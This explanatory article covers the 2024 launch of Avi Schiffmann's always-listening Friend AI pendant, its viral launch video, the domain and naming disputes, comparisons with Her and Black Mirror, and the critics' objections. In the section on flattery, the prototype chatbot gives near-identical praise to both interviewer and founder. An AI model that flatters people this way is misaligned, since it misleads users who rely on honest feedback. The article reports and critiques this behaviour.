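# The July 2024 launch video for the Friend AI pendant and how the public received it

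## What was the Friend pendant, and what did Schiffmann announce on 30 July 2024?

Friend is a microphone worn as a pendant and paired with a chatbot. The American developer Avi Schiffmann, then 21, announced it on 30 July 2024, priced at $99. The microphone picks up nearby speech all day, and the chatbot replies by text message on the wearer's phone. Schiffmann presented it as an AI companion, intended for conversation and emotional support rather than completing tasks. The short film he posted on X to launch it drew more than 23 million views and a lot of mockery.

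Friend put a companion chatbot into a wearable device. Companion chatbots already had devoted users on services such as Replika and Character.AI, but Schiffmann complained to Pierce (2024), in *Your new AI Friend is almost ready to meet you*, that people log in, chat and log off, so the chatbot shares nothing of the rest of their day. Wearable AI had done badly that year. Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, both sold as all-round assistants, had received poor reviews, according to Dezeen's *Wearable Friend device aims to fight loneliness with AI companionship*.

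### Schiffmann and Tab

Schiffmann became known in 2020, at 17, for a website that tracked Covid-19 cases. According to *Meet the Harvard dropout who made an AI necklace* (Roytburg, 2024), tens of millions of people used it daily at the height of the pandemic, and it won him a Webby Award, a prize for internet work. He dropped out of Harvard after one semester, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and built a site to match refugees with people who had spare rooms. He claims the site housed 100,000 Ukrainians.

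Schiffmann's first pendant was Tab. On 1 October 2023 he announced on X that he had built "the world's most personal wearable AI", in a post that Saturday Startup Stories reproduced. The Japan Times (2023) described a round plastic case with a microphone that sent live audio to an AI model, which sent its answers to the phone as text. Tab was mainly meant to help wearers remember things, such as what people had said in a meeting it had recorded.

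Schiffmann's first product, Tab, existed only as a demo in October 2023, which is sometimes given as its release date. It was still a prototype when VentureBeat reported pre-orders at $600, with shipping planned for the second half of 2024. Fox News put early sales at $100,000, or fewer than 170 pendants at that price.

Schiffmann traces the change of plan to a trip to Japan. He was alone in a Tokyo high-rise and wanted "someone to really just be there with me", he said in Fast Company Middle East's *This always-listening AI necklace wants to be your new best friend*. He described a more gradual change to Waite (2024), in *Are AI ‘friends’ the answer to humanity’s loneliness epidemic?*, saying that the more he talked to Tab, the more he liked simply talking to it. The two accounts are compatible, and Tab had never been purely an office tool. In 2023 he had asked it how he came across on a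 podcast, and it told him to listen better.

Schiffmann also had a commercial reason. "No one is going to beat Apple or OpenAI at building Jarvis," he told Pierce, meaning the all-purpose computer assistant in the *Iron Man* films. A small startup had a better chance with something those companies were not selling.

### How the pendant was meant to work

Schiffmann called the hardware "a fancy Bluetooth microphone with a shell around it". The shell was a white disc about the size of a flattened ping-pong ball, with a light in the middle and a battery that lasted about 15 hours. By default, the microphone was always on, picking up surrounding speech without a button press or a wake word such as "Hey Siri".

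The pendant connected to an iPhone over Bluetooth. Dexerto's *Company reveals wearable AI “Friend” & we spoke to its founder* reported that the device needed a constant internet connection, which the phone supplied. Software turned the speech into text and passed it to a large language model, an AI system that writes replies after training on vast amounts of text. At launch this was Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Fast Company Middle East named ChatGPT instead, probably because Schiffmann had only recently switched. The reply appeared in an app on the phone, since the pendant had no speaker.

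To speak to the chatbot directly, the wearer pressed the light, and the pendant vibrated in response so there was no need to look down. In a post on X quoted in iClarified's *Friend Wants to Be Your AI Companion [Video]* (2024), Schiffmann explained that he wanted the microphone on the rest of the time as well, so that the wearer wouldn't have to supply context. Someone could walk out of a meeting, say "that was crazy", and get a sensible answer because the pendant had already picked up the meeting. Roytburg watched Schiffmann wait 10 to 20 seconds for the prototype's replies, which Schiffmann said would come faster by the time the device shipped.

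The chatbot also texted the wearer unprompted. Shortly before the interview with Pierce, Schiffmann's own prototype, which he called Emily, wished him luck. The company described this feature as though the device had a mind. According to the website's FAQ, reproduced in Mind Matters' *AI: The Future of Friendship?* (2024), the pendant was "forming their own internal thoughts" and had "free will for when they decide to reach out to you". Schiffmann told Waite that it wrote "internal diary entries" in the background. This means that the language model writes notes on what the microphone has picked up, and the program sometimes sends a text based on them. The company did not explain in the FAQ what triggers a text.

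"If you lose or damage your friend there is no recovery plan," the company warned on its website. A replacement pendant would start with no memory of its owner. This limitation was deliberate, as Schiffmann wanted the companion to feel present and mortal. Several reporters compared it to the Tamagotchi, the 1990s electronic pet that could die of neglect.

### The offer

Schiffmann's announcement on X is dated 30 July 2024, the International Day of Friendship. Roytburg dates the film to 31 July, a day late. On the website, Schiffmann published a blog post that began "friend is an expression of how lonely I've felt", in which he also thanked the artists and engineers who had worked with him.

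Pre-orders opened that day at $99, with no subscription. The company promised shipping in the first quarter of 2025, only to the United States and Canada and only for iPhone owners, with Android to follow if enough people asked. Schiffmann told Pierce that he planned to ship the first 30,000 in January. Tab's $600 had included a year of service valued at $50 a month, so the new price was a steep cut, and an odd one for a product with running costs: a company that relies on a commercial language model keeps paying for as long as its customers keep talking. (Friend 2.0, the version with a speaker that came out two years later, cost $249, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*.)

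Buyers had to take the device on trust. When Roytburg asked to try it, Schiffmann refused and said a version fit for review would be ready by October. He told Pierce he was announcing a prototype because the publicity would give him credibility and leverage with manufacturers.

### What happened to the recordings

According to iClarified, the company made three privacy promises on its website. The company said it would keep no audio or transcripts beyond the chatbot's context window, the limited amount of recent text a language model can use when it replies. It would also encrypt all data end to end and let users delete all of the chatbot's memories with one click.

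Reporters disagreed about where the data went. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* reported that the memories were stored on the necklace, "with nothing uploaded to cloud servers". Dezeen reported that all recorded data went to the cloud for processing. Fast Company Middle East reported the same and added that the pendant had no internal storage.

Only the cloud version fits a device running on Claude 3.5. Anthropic runs that model on servers and does not offer it for download, so a conversation has to leave the phone, at least as text, before a reply can come back. MacRumors may have based its account on the rule that the memories are lost with the necklace, but that rule doesn't establish where they are stored. A company can store data on a server and still make it unrecoverable once the device is gone, for instance by keeping the only decryption key on the device.

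It is harder to tell whether the sound itself left the phone or only a transcript did. In *Friend's Always Listening Doesn't Add Up*, samikahil (2024) tried to work this out from costs. The post ends by recommending a different product, so it is not disinterested, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. If 10,000 pendants each picked up four hours of speech a day, they would produce 2.4 million minutes of audio daily. At $0.0018 a minute, half the lowest list price found for a commercial transcription service, transcribing it would cost about $1.6 million a year. Selling those pendants at $99 each would bring in $990,000 once. Rented servers running a free speech-recognition model would still cost more than $30 per user per year. The pendant itself probably lacked the processing power for transcription, which left the iPhone, though using it would reduce accuracy and battery life. If Schiffmann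 chose that option, his servers might have received only text. The estimate rests on guesses about usage, and the company may not have chosen the cheaper option.

The promises also covered less than they seemed to. End-to-end encryption normally means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, not the servers that carry it. Here a server had to read the text to answer it, so encryption could protect the data in transit and in storage but not during processing. The pledge on audio and transcripts did not cover the notes that the software wrote about its owner. The promises appeared on a product page, but according to Zerotech Blog's *'Black Mirror'-like Friend companion has AI startup founders beefing* (2024), a copy of a Mashable article, neither the terms and conditions nor the privacy policy restricted what the company could do with the information it received.

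### The $1.8 million name

Much of the first day's ridicule concerned the web address. Schiffmann had bought friend.com on 6 February 2024. *Friend.com sells for $1.88M* (Hackney, 2024) puts the price at $1,887,843, roughly three-quarters of the $2.5 million his company had raised. One poster on X said they would be furious if they were an investor. It then emerged that Schiffmann was paying in instalments, which eased the strain on the company's cash without lowering the price.

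He defended the purchase in several ways over the next two weeks. Marcus, in *Startup that went viral for odd personal AI ‘friend’ necklace spent $1.8m*, quotes him as saying "I view this as saving money," because the domain was a one-time cost and would let him spend much less on marketing. He told Business Insider that such purchases were "the point of VC money" and pointed out that Elon Musk had paid about $11 million for Tesla.com. By the time he spoke to Roytburg, he had dropped the publicity argument and said that the name "keeps the artwork consistent". He also told the news site TechCrunch that the domain had already paid for itself. Hackney (2024), in *Maybe Friend wasn’t crazy for spending $1.8M on a domain after all*, could not see how and guessed that he meant the value of the brand.

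The marketing argument has some merit, because news outlets ran whole stories about the web address, and each one publicized the pendant. But by the published figures, the full price of the address left the company about $600,000 of the money it had raised, and it still had to finish the device and manufacture 30,000 units.

### Shevchenko's claim to the name

Another founder was already selling an AI necklace called Friend. Nik Shevchenko, 23, ran a San Francisco startup called Based Hardware, and his device recorded the wearer's conversations and produced summaries and advice. Its purpose was closer to the old Tab's than to that of Schiffmann's new pendant. It was also open source, so anyone could copy the design and build one.

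404 Media's *AI Companion Device Releases Diss Track Against ‘Friend’* reports that, twelve hours after the announcement, Shevchenko posted a 32-second rap accusing Schiffmann of theft. One line was "Renamed your Tab, jacked my style." He also challenged Schiffmann to a fight. Gizmodo's *Developer Says the ‘Friend’ AI Amulet Ripped Off His Project* dates the rap to Thursday, two days after the announcement, but Zerotech Blog and Business Insider support the earlier time.

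Schiffmann answered that Shevchenko had copied first his device and then its name. Each man cited dates, and Indie Hackers' *A Battle Between "Friends"* gives another.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Schiffmann starts work on Tab, by his own account | 404 Media |
| 25 January 2024 | Schiffmann texts a Friend logo to Mickey Friedman, founder of the design company Flair AI, with the words "renamed Tab" | 404 Media, Gizmodo |
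| 6 February 2024 | Schiffmann buys friend.com | 404 Media |
| 14 March 2024 | Shevchenko asks on X for people to help build an open-source Tab | Zerotech Blog |
| March 2024 | Shevchenko introduces his Friend (Schiffmann believes it was April) | 404 Media |
| 24 June 2024 | Shevchenko announces the necklace's launch on his blog | Gizmodo |
| 26 July 2024 | Shevchenko launches it on Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products | Indie Hackers |
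| 30 July 2024 | Schiffmann announces his Friend | Indie Hackers |

Shevchenko used the name publicly about four months before Schiffmann did. Schiffmann had chosen it earlier in private, and the receipt for his $1.8 million purchase of friend.com is strong evidence that he intended to use it.

There is only testimony on whether Shevchenko knew of that choice. Friedman said that a mutual acquaintance had told Shevchenko about it. Shevchenko said that his team came up with the name at a hackathon, where they had an hour to pick one. He also told Business Insider that he had modeled his pendant on Adeus, another open-source pendant, and not on Tab. That is hard to accept in full given his own post of 14 March, and the developer of Adeus had himself likened it to Tab. Gizmodo at first wrote that there was "plenty of evidence" for Shevchenko's side but later withdrew the remark.

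Shevchenko eventually gave up the name. In January 2025 he presented his device as Omi at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *'Omi' Wants To Boost Your Productivity Using AI and a 'Brain Interface'*.

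## What did the launch video show, and why did viewers compare it with Her and Black Mirror?

The launch video is a short film in which actors play young people wearing the pendant. Schiffmann posted it on X with the words "introducing friend. not imaginary." and on YouTube under the title "Friend Reveal Trailer". Sandwich, a Los Angeles advertising studio, produced it with a full professional crew, although the pendant was still a prototype. *Not Imaginary*, Sandwich's page for the film, credits Adam Lisagor as creative director, Kailee McGee as director and both as writers. It also lists five actors, a composer (Colin Yarck), a colorist (Adolfo Martinelli) and three people for visual effects.

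The chatbot's messages in the film were probably scripted too. Business Insider called them "canned", and McGee and Lisagor presumably wrote them along with everything else.

Protos' *Friend AI spent millions on mimicking friendship* put the film's cost at $250,000 but gave no source, so the figure is unconfirmed. If it is right, the film cost a tenth of the $2.5 million the company had raised.

### The four scenes

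The film has four scenes, each with a different wearer. In the first, a woman is alone in the woods. Waite and TechRadar's *The AI Friend necklace is the worst parts of Fight Club* both describe a hike, though Mind Matters took her for a runner. She reaches a viewpoint and talks aloud about the walk, and the chatbot comments on it by text.

In the second scene, a young man sits on a couch playing a video game with friends. He is losing, and the chatbot texts him to make fun of him. TweakTown's *'Friend' the new $99 wearable AI that can bully you* took its headline from this moment and wondered who would buy the device. The character doesn't mind, and according to Waite, his face lights up when he looks at his phone. The teasing is an exception, since Dezeen found the chatbot's tone in the film mostly positive and supportive.

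In the third scene, a woman on her lunch break eats falafel and watches a show on her phone. The chatbot texts her, "This show is completely underrated," and then, "How's the falafel?" She tells the pendant that the falafel is "dank" (slang for very good) and that she could eat one every day.

TweakTown noticed that the woman had not mentioned her falafel before the pendant asked about it. The question seemed to require a camera, and the pendant has none, as GeekWire reported. The microphone could have picked up her order at the counter, and it could certainly have picked up the sound of the show. But the video doesn't explain this, so a viewer could easily think the pendant can see.

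The last scene takes place on a rooftop, about a minute and a half into the film. A young woman in a yellow top sits across from a young man, plainly on a date. "She goes everywhere with you, right?" he asks, meaning the pendant. "Yep!" she says. An awkward silence follows. She reaches for the pendant, stops before pressing it, and looks at him instead.

### How far it spread

The post on X had 11.8 million views, 8,100 reposts and 10,000 likes after one day, according to Know Your Meme's *Friend (AI Device)*. *Why AI’s fake friends will bring us together* (Griffin, 2024) reported 23 million views on 4 August, and Roytburg reported 23.7 million on 12 August. So about half of the views came on the first day, and the post had almost stopped spreading by the end of the first week. The video had far fewer views on YouTube, where TweakTown found just over 90,000 in the early days, on a channel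 with fewer than 500 subscribers.

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so the post's 23 million views do not mean that 23 million people watched the film. On the first day, fewer than one view in a thousand led to a like, and the post had nearly as many reposts as likes. Posts usually get far more likes than reposts, so many of the people who shared this one may have done so because they found it strange or funny.

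The best-known reply came from Marques Brownlee, who reviews consumer technology on YouTube and in April had called Humane's AI Pin the worst product he had ever reviewed. "Wait this isn't a skit?" he wrote. His reply had 18,000 likes within a day, almost twice as many as the film. Know Your Meme says he and Schiffmann then had an exchange, but does not quote it.

Some viewers liked the film. Roytburg found people on X who called the pendant a "genius" solution to loneliness and others who wrote "horror movie" and "disgusting".

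### Why it looked like fiction

Brownlee had taken the advertisement for a parody, or joked that he had. Others also had trouble seeing it as a real advertisement. Laptop Mag's *This wearable AI wants to be your 'Friend'* said the launch felt like viral marketing for *Black Mirror*, a British television series of separate stories, usually about technology that goes wrong. Gript, an Irish news site, called the film "indistinguishable in style or tone" from recent dystopian films and series.

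The music was part of the reason. One YouTube commenter complained that the "creepy music" worked against the advertisement because the company needed the pendant to seem normal, "and your music says 'black mirror'". The visuals had a similar effect. Griffin called the film "saturated" and "Black Mirror-esque", and Business Insider called it "A24-style", after the American company known for moody independent films. The characters were another reason. Two of the four wearers have no human company, and Roytburg described the whole cast as "seemingly lonely people" who share mundane thoughts with a pendant and end up smiling at their phones.

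The film also takes all of this seriously. Sandwich says its brand films are less direct than its other work and are meant to leave the viewer with a feeling, and this one fits that description. It never tells viewers what to think of a woman chatting to her necklace over lunch, so those who already find that sad will find the film sad.

MacRumors wrote that the video "could be the start to an episode of Black Mirror". Many episodes open with attractive people enjoying a new device and show the harm later. An advertisement in which everything goes well can look just like those first few minutes, and viewers who knew the series could imagine the harm that would follow.

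### Her

Spike Jonze wrote and directed *Her* (2013). Joaquin Phoenix plays Theodore, a lonely man in a near-future Los Angeles who writes other people's personal letters for a living and can't bring himself to sign his divorce papers. He installs a new operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson, which names itself Samantha. Samantha sorts his email, then keeps him company, and the two fall in love. Late in the film he learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards she and the other operating systems leave.

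*Her* was already in the news in the summer of 2024. In May, OpenAI had demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted the word "her". Johansson then objected that one of the voices sounded like hers, and OpenAI withdrew it. Gript also mentions a Japanese startup whose name was inspired by the film and which claimed more than 5,000 users for an app on which people date and marry chatbots.

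*Her* matches the pendant most closely in that the user takes the companion along. Theodore carries a small device in his shirt pocket with its camera facing out, and he takes Samantha to the beach, to a fair and on a picnic with another couple. Schiffmann wanted much the same thing. In an interview quoted by Gript, he described a layover in Sydney during which his prototype told him it would love to see the sunrise with him. He got up at 5:30, walked to the beach and described the sunrise to it aloud. The hiker in the launch video does nearly the same. Samantha also contacts Theodore unprompted, as the pendant's chatbot does with its user. In the video, the man on the rooftop calls the pendant "she".

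The comparison with *Her* is weaker when it comes to voice and sight. The romance in the film depends mostly on Samantha's voice, since she has no body or face, whereas the pendant sent texts. When Dexerto asked why, Schiffmann said that "voice [output] is stupid" and that reading a text is faster, more private and less prone to glitches. That difference ended with Friend 2.0. Samantha can also see, while Schiffmann had to tell his prototype what the sunrise looked like.

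Theodore falls in love with the software in *Her*, while in the video the woman on the rooftop is on a date with a man and the other three wearers treat the chatbot as a friend. Schiffmann told Waite that people exaggerate how many users want romance from a chatbot, though he also said he wouldn't stop those who do.

A comparison with *Her* could be neutral or even kind, since Jonze takes Theodore's feelings seriously and many viewers come away liking Samantha. T3, a gadget magazine, called the pendant a cross between *Her* and a *Black Mirror* episode, but it opened by saying, without much alarm, that the 2013 film comes closer to reality every day. PC Gamer was wearier in *New AI companion goes all Black Mirror*, writing, "We've been here already in the movies."

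### Black Mirror

Most people who mentioned *Black Mirror* meant the series in general. BroBible, an American men's site, named two episodes.

"Be Right Back" (2013) opens the second season. Martha's partner, Ash, dies in a car accident, and a friend signs her up for a service that imitates the dead using their messages and posts. Martha first texts the imitation, then uploads recordings of Ash so it can talk to her by phone, and finally orders a synthetic body. The body is almost like Ash, which she finds unbearable, and the episode ends years later with it living in her attic.

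The middle of the episode resembles the launch video. Martha takes her phone on walks along the coast and talks to the imitation about the view, while ignoring calls from her sister. When she drops the phone and it breaks, she panics. The software later tells her not to worry, because it isn't stored in the phone. Schiffmann chose a harsher rule for his device, under which an owner who loses the pendant also loses the companion.

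But the episode is about grief, whereas the pendant's chatbot starts as a stranger and isn't a copy of anyone. Martha suffers because she keeps comparing the imitation with the man she knew, and a Friend owner has no original to compare the chatbot with. Both do raise a simpler worry, that someone might talk to a device and stop answering the people close to her, as Martha does with her sister.

"White Christmas" is a feature-length Black Mirror special from December 2014, although BroBible places it in the second season, whose episodes came out almost two years earlier. Jon Hamm plays Matt, whose job involves "cookies", digital copies of living people's minds. A rich woman has herself copied so that the copy can run her house, because she thinks no one else would know her tastes so well. The copy believes that it is the woman and refuses to work. Matt changes its sense of time so that it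 lives through six months of empty solitude in a few seconds, and it then agrees to run the house.

BroBible thought the products in the episode looked "vaguely similar" to the pendant, and they do, since the copy is housed in a small, white, egg-shaped device on the kitchen counter. But the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection, because many consumer electronics are small, white and rounded. PC Gamer, for example, thought the pendant looked like an AirTag, Apple's tracking disc.

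An earlier story in the same episode, which BroBible doesn't mention, is a better match. As a sideline, Matt coaches shy men on how to pick up women. He watches and listens through an implant in the client's eye and gives advice that only the client can hear. One client meets a woman at an office party, and she doesn't know anyone else is listening. The rooftop scene in the launch video also includes a listener on a date, but the man knows about the pendant and jokes about it.

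The captive mind is the most disturbing idea in "White Christmas", but it fits the pendant least. The copy in the episode is conscious and suffers, and nobody had shown this to be true of Claude 3.5. Schiffmann's comments about his prototype strengthened the comparison, though. He told Business Insider, "It's nice to be with a sentient entity," and told Roytburg that language models could become "genuinely sentient" very soon. Waite, who was reminded of *Frankenstein*, reported that Schiffmann regularly had to wipe the prototype's memory during development. According to Waite, it had also objected to his plan to mass-produce it, writing "you're making... me? for everyone?", and later raised the subject again.

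Those messages are poor evidence that the prototype had a mind. A language model trained on human writing, a good deal of it about unhappy robots, tends to produce lines like these when its maker says he is going to copy it. Schiffmann told Waite that most users should think of the pendant as a very clever toy, which is inconsistent with believing that the prototype might be sentient. If he did believe that, regularly wiping its memory was close to what Matt does in his job.

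TechRadar compared the video instead with *Fight Club* and *A Beautiful Mind*, in which the hero's close companion turns out to exist only in his head. It made up a similar plot, in which a woman named Jenny falls for a man named Claude who never eats, never touches her and comments on her heart rate. She tries to rob a bank on his advice, and the police find a glowing pendant among her belongings. The joke plays on the slogan "not imaginary". The plot conveys isolation, but in the launch video other people can see the pendant and know what it is.

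### "Too good"

Schiffmann admitted to Business Insider that he had not expected the reaction. "I honestly think it's because the video was too good," he said, adding that this was perhaps his biggest mistake. He thought nobody had made as good a video about AI companionship since *Her*, which his critics also cited, though he was using the film as a standard of quality.

He had a point, because Brownlee, Gript and the YouTube commenter were all responding to how the film looked and sounded. A plain demonstration of a microphone and an app would hardly have reminded anyone of A24, and it would probably have reached far fewer people.

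But the explanation covers only some of the comparisons. Domus' *The AI-powered Friend is one of the most depressing gadgets* (2024) opens with a plain description of the device and then says that this is not the synopsis of a *Black Mirror* episode. Domus, an Italian design magazine, doesn't discuss the film, so its comparison would hold even if Sandwich had never made it. BroBible's would too, because it depends on plots. The film brought the idea to millions of people and gave it an eerie mood, but many of them would have disliked the idea anyway.

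### The last scene

Viewers argued most about what the woman on the roof does with her hand. Griffin called the film "in many ways an argument against itself", because at the crucial moment she is better off without the product. He reported that some people had used the scene as a "gotcha" against Schiffmann. TechRadar read the scene as a concession, since even the developers seemed to understand that people need real friends. According to Griffin, Schiffmann suggested that this was the point and that the pendant was meant to bring people together.

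Accounts differ on how the scene ends. Mind Matters puts the gesture before the exchange about going everywhere, which would give the pendant the last line. Griffin puts the gesture last. Waite and TechRadar also treat the gesture as the ending, so Griffin's order is more likely, and it fits Schiffmann's reading better.

Mind Matters considered a third possibility, that the pendant is meant to keep people company until they find someone, and pointed out that the gaming scene doesn't fit. The wearer in that scene is in a room full of friends and still checks his phone. The scene does fit Schiffmann's comment to Business Insider that an AI could be one of a person's five close friends. Together, the two scenes suggest a companion that joins in during easy moments and otherwise stays out of the way.

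That idea is coherent, and the "gotcha" is weaker than it looked, because an advertisement for a phone can show someone putting it away for dinner without undermining the case for phones. But the scene flatters the pendant by implying that it will stay out of the way if the woman decides not to press it. As the company described the product, the chatbot could also text her unprompted, and an awkward silence on a date is the sort of thing it might comment on. Waite made the simpler point that the pendant is still around her neck, listening.

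Not every viewer saw a romance. One YouTube commenter joked that the man visibly decides, a minute and a half into the video, not to see the woman again.

Like the launch video, *Her* ends on a rooftop. After Samantha leaves, Theodore goes up to the roof with his friend Amy, who has also lost an AI companion, and they sit side by side looking out over the city. McGee and Lisagor may or may not have had that scene in mind, but in theirs the AI companion is still present.

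## What did critics object to, and how did Schiffmann answer them?

Critics mainly objected that the pendant would replace human friends, flatter its owner, and listen to people without their consent, and that a phone app could do the same job. Schiffmann gave many interviews around the launch and had some answer to each objection.

### Replacing people

On launch day, Peter Biles wrote in Mind Matters that people need friends who can talk to them face to face, hug them and go for walks. He didn't believe a necklace that occasionally sends texts could meet that need.

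Schiffmann replied that the pendant would supplement a person's friends. "I don't think this should be the only person you should talk to," he told Pierce. He cited to GeekWire the motivational speaker Jim Rohn's saying that you are the average of the five people you spend the most time with, and suggested that an AI could be one of the five. He told Business Insider that it could "fill in gaps" when someone was traveling or wanted to talk late at night. He got the idea on a lonely trip to Tokyo, while his friends were asleep in other time zones, according to Mercer Island Reporter's *Schiffmann brings always-listening AI companion to life* (2024).

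The Tokyo example works because a friend who is asleep loses nothing when someone talks to a chatbot instead. The saying about five people works less well. It concerns time, which is limited, so an AI that takes one of the five places displaces a person. It also depends on the customer having four other friends. Business Insider noted that nearly 10% of Americans say they have no close friends, and a product for loneliness is likely to attract some of them. Schiffmann's own habits didn't help his case. He said he had plenty of friends, but he also told Fast Company Middle East that he sometimes talked to the pendant more than to real people and that it was "probably my most consistent friend".

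Nobody could test in 2024 whether owners would see less of their friends, since no customer had a pendant yet. Some critics' objections didn't depend on the answer. The British magazine Prospect pointed out that an AI friend never has a breakup or a bad day at work, so its owner gets no practice in empathy or patience. That is a serious worry for someone whose main company is a chatbot, though much less so for someone with four human friends.

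Ripley Stroud, a philosophy doctoral student, went further in an essay prompted by the company's 2025 subway advertisements. She granted that the pendant could be a friend in the sense of Aristotle's "friendships of utility", in which one party is useful to the other, but she thought it would be a bad one. She loves her friends partly for things that have nothing to do with her, such as their taste in television and the months they spend busy with their own lives, and a pendant that exists only for its owner lacks these.

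Schiffmann would probably accept that description and say it is the appeal. He told Waite that at eleven at night, "I know for sure it's going to respond to me." The disagreement is therefore about what a friend is for. Stroud reads Aristotle as holding that a merely useful friendship is still worth something, so her argument is stronger against a companion worn all day than against one that someone turns to at night in a hotel.

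### Flattery

AppleInsider complained that social media already tells people what they want to hear, and that the pendant would praise whatever its owner did. Schiffmann had himself told Pierce that the chatbot was "very supportive, very validating" and would encourage the user's ideas. But he told Waite that "you don't want to talk to a yes man", and he told GeekWire that the chatbot could give critical feedback.

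These statements can both be true, since good friends are encouraging most of the time but object when it matters. Schiffmann needed to show that his chatbot objected at least sometimes.

The closest thing to a test came when Schiffmann visited Fortune's office in August 2024 and asked Emily, his prototype, how he was doing in the interview with Roytburg. The chatbot texted that he was handling the tough questions really well and that it loved how he was "not shying away from the controversies". At Roytburg's request, Schiffmann then asked how Roytburg was doing. The chatbot replied that she was doing a great job, with "tough and thoughtful questions", and that it loved that she too was "not shying away from the controversies".

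When she pointed out the similarity and asked whether Emily got repetitive, Schiffmann said "not really", but then largely conceded the point. He said the replies sometimes matter less than being able to talk and have something "kind of vaguely say something relevant" back.

Two questions to one prototype are weak evidence. Both invited a compliment, and the second answer may have echoed the first because a language model's input usually includes its own recent replies, and it tends to repeat their wording. A polite person might also have praised both of them. But the exchange took place live in front of a reporter, and it is consistent with the messages that Schiffmann selected himself. After the interview with Pierce, he sent a screenshot of a message from Emily that read, "You did great in that interview, Avi."

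Schiffmann told Waite that he and the prototype argued all the time, and told Roytburg that Emily sometimes gave him the silent treatment. But most of what he described was the chatbot acting hurt over his plan to mass-produce it. AppleInsider noticed that the chatbot also teases the gamer in the launch video. Sulking and teasing make a chatbot seem less servile, but neither tells its owner that he is wrong about something important. The closest example is a text Waite quoted, in which the chatbot asked about the mass-production plan, "you sure that's a good idea?" When Roytburg later heard the chatbot being asked about the plan, it called it "a bit overwhelming" but said it was excited to help so many people.

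How much a chatbot flatters depends on its language model and the instructions its maker adds, and the pendant's model was not settled. Schiffmann told GeekWire that it ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, and told Dexerto that it used a mix of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3. His assurance about critical feedback expressed what he wanted, and the only independent evidence suggested the opposite.

### The people nearby

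The pendant picks up everyone within range, but only the wearer has chosen to use it. Christopher Register, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, offered two ways to think about how this affects others.

In Register's first model, the pendant enhances the wearer, like a better pair of ears and a better memory. People rely on the limits of ordinary ears and memories. Two diners will discuss something private in a restaurant because the people at the next table are busy with their own conversation. If one of those people wears a pendant, the diners lose that protection, even if the wearer has no interest in them. Register doesn't derive a rule about consent from this model, but it seems to follow that people who talk in public accept the risk that a distracted stranger will overhear them, not that a microphone is always on. They also can't object to a microphone they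 don't know about.

In Register's second model, the pendant is an extra party in the room. Someone who confides in a friend wearing one also confides in the chatbot, which may comment afterward. Register suspects that current language models can't think, but he doubts that this matters much here. A person who believes the chatbot might be judging them may say less, and its comments could turn the wearer against an old friend, as a new partner's sometimes do. If AI systems one day do think and judge, he argues, wearers may have a duty to ask before taking one into somebody's home and to announce it at work. He suggests that wearers adopt a simple version of this now by treating the pendant like a person and not bringing it to a gathering uninvited.

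Schiffmann's best-known reply to objections about keeping the microphone on was "You wouldn't put headphones over your dog," which he used with both Waite and Business Insider. It explains why he wanted the microphone on, since a companion that can't hear can't offer much company. But it doesn't address the concerns of other people the microphone might pick up.

The comparison to a dog fails on the enhancement model because a dog can't tell its owner what people at the next table said. Waite objected similarly that his dog wasn't smart enough to remember everything he said and build a profile of him. The pendant's website, however, invited owners to "gossip about what your friend overheard", a line Marcus quoted. The comparison works better on the extra-party model, since people put up with a dog in the room while they talk. But they can see the dog, and it won't repeat anything. Considerate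 owners also ask before bringing a dog to somebody's house, which is Register's rule.

The company's privacy promises gave bystanders no way to view or delete anything. Register wrote that the company had not yet answered his questions about how long it might store data. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, one of the more sympathetic commentators, called the pendant "a privacy disaster just waiting to happen" in *AI Friend or AI Friendo?*. Schiffmann was already thinking about collecting more data, and said in a reply on X that later versions could have cameras (The Washington Times, 2024).

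Of the four objections, this is the one he came closest to not answering at all.

### Why not an app?

Laptop Mag thought buyers had learned from the year's failed AI gadgets to ask, "Why isn't it an app?" The Rabbit R1 had turned out to be little more than an Android app in a plastic case. Owners of Schiffmann's pendant also had to take out a phone to read every reply, which seemed to defeat the purpose of a separate device.

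Dexerto asked Schiffmann why Friend was not an app. He answered that with an app, "you could only talk to your friend in an app", so chatting would be the whole activity. The pendant was always listening, he said, so it could take part in whatever its owner was doing. He told Roytburg that he was selling "context". He said that someone whose girlfriend broke up with him while he was wearing the pendant would pay any amount to talk about what he did wrong with the friend that had been there.

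Schiffmann complained to Fast Company Middle East that most rival chatbots start each session as a blank slate, but an app can also keep notes from one conversation to the next. The case for hardware is stronger, because a microphone on the chest hears more clearly than a phone in a bag, and pressing a button is quicker than opening an app. Laptop Mag suspected another motive for making a pendant, which was that Apple's privacy rules would probably stop an ordinary app from listening all day. iPhone apps can in fact keep recording in the background once a user starts them, but the phone shows an indicator while they do, which a pendant avoids.

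Schiffmann also wanted an object that people could get attached to, as they did to the Tamagotchi. The pendant, a silent plastic disc, could offer that in a way an app can't.

Schiffmann's answer had substance, but it raises the concern about bystanders again, because the context that an app would miss is largely other people talking. In his own example, the pendant can explain what went wrong only because it listened to the girlfriend while she ended the relationship, and he didn't suggest that anyone would have asked her permission.

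### Art, a toy and God

Schiffmann also had several defenses that did not answer any particular objection. He told Roytburg that Friend was an "art project first, real product second". He had said something similar before the mockery began. On the morning of the launch, the Mercer Island Reporter quoted him calling it "a big art project, in a sense" and saying that "if you view your work as art, you have no competition". He described his Covid and refugee websites to Business Insider in the same way.

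The art defense, even if it was sincere, treats the objections as part of the art and answers none of them. Schiffmann told Roytburg that reading tens of thousands of opinions was entertaining and gave him "a big window into their soul". He used the idea again in 2025, when he told Fortune (2025) that the graffiti on his subway advertisements was "so artistically validating". Griffin took the art reading seriously enough to suggest that the pendant might not need to be released to make its point about loneliness. But customers were paying $99 for something they expected to work. Schiffmann was also looking for more investment, and he told Business Insider, "I fully plan on winning the industry."

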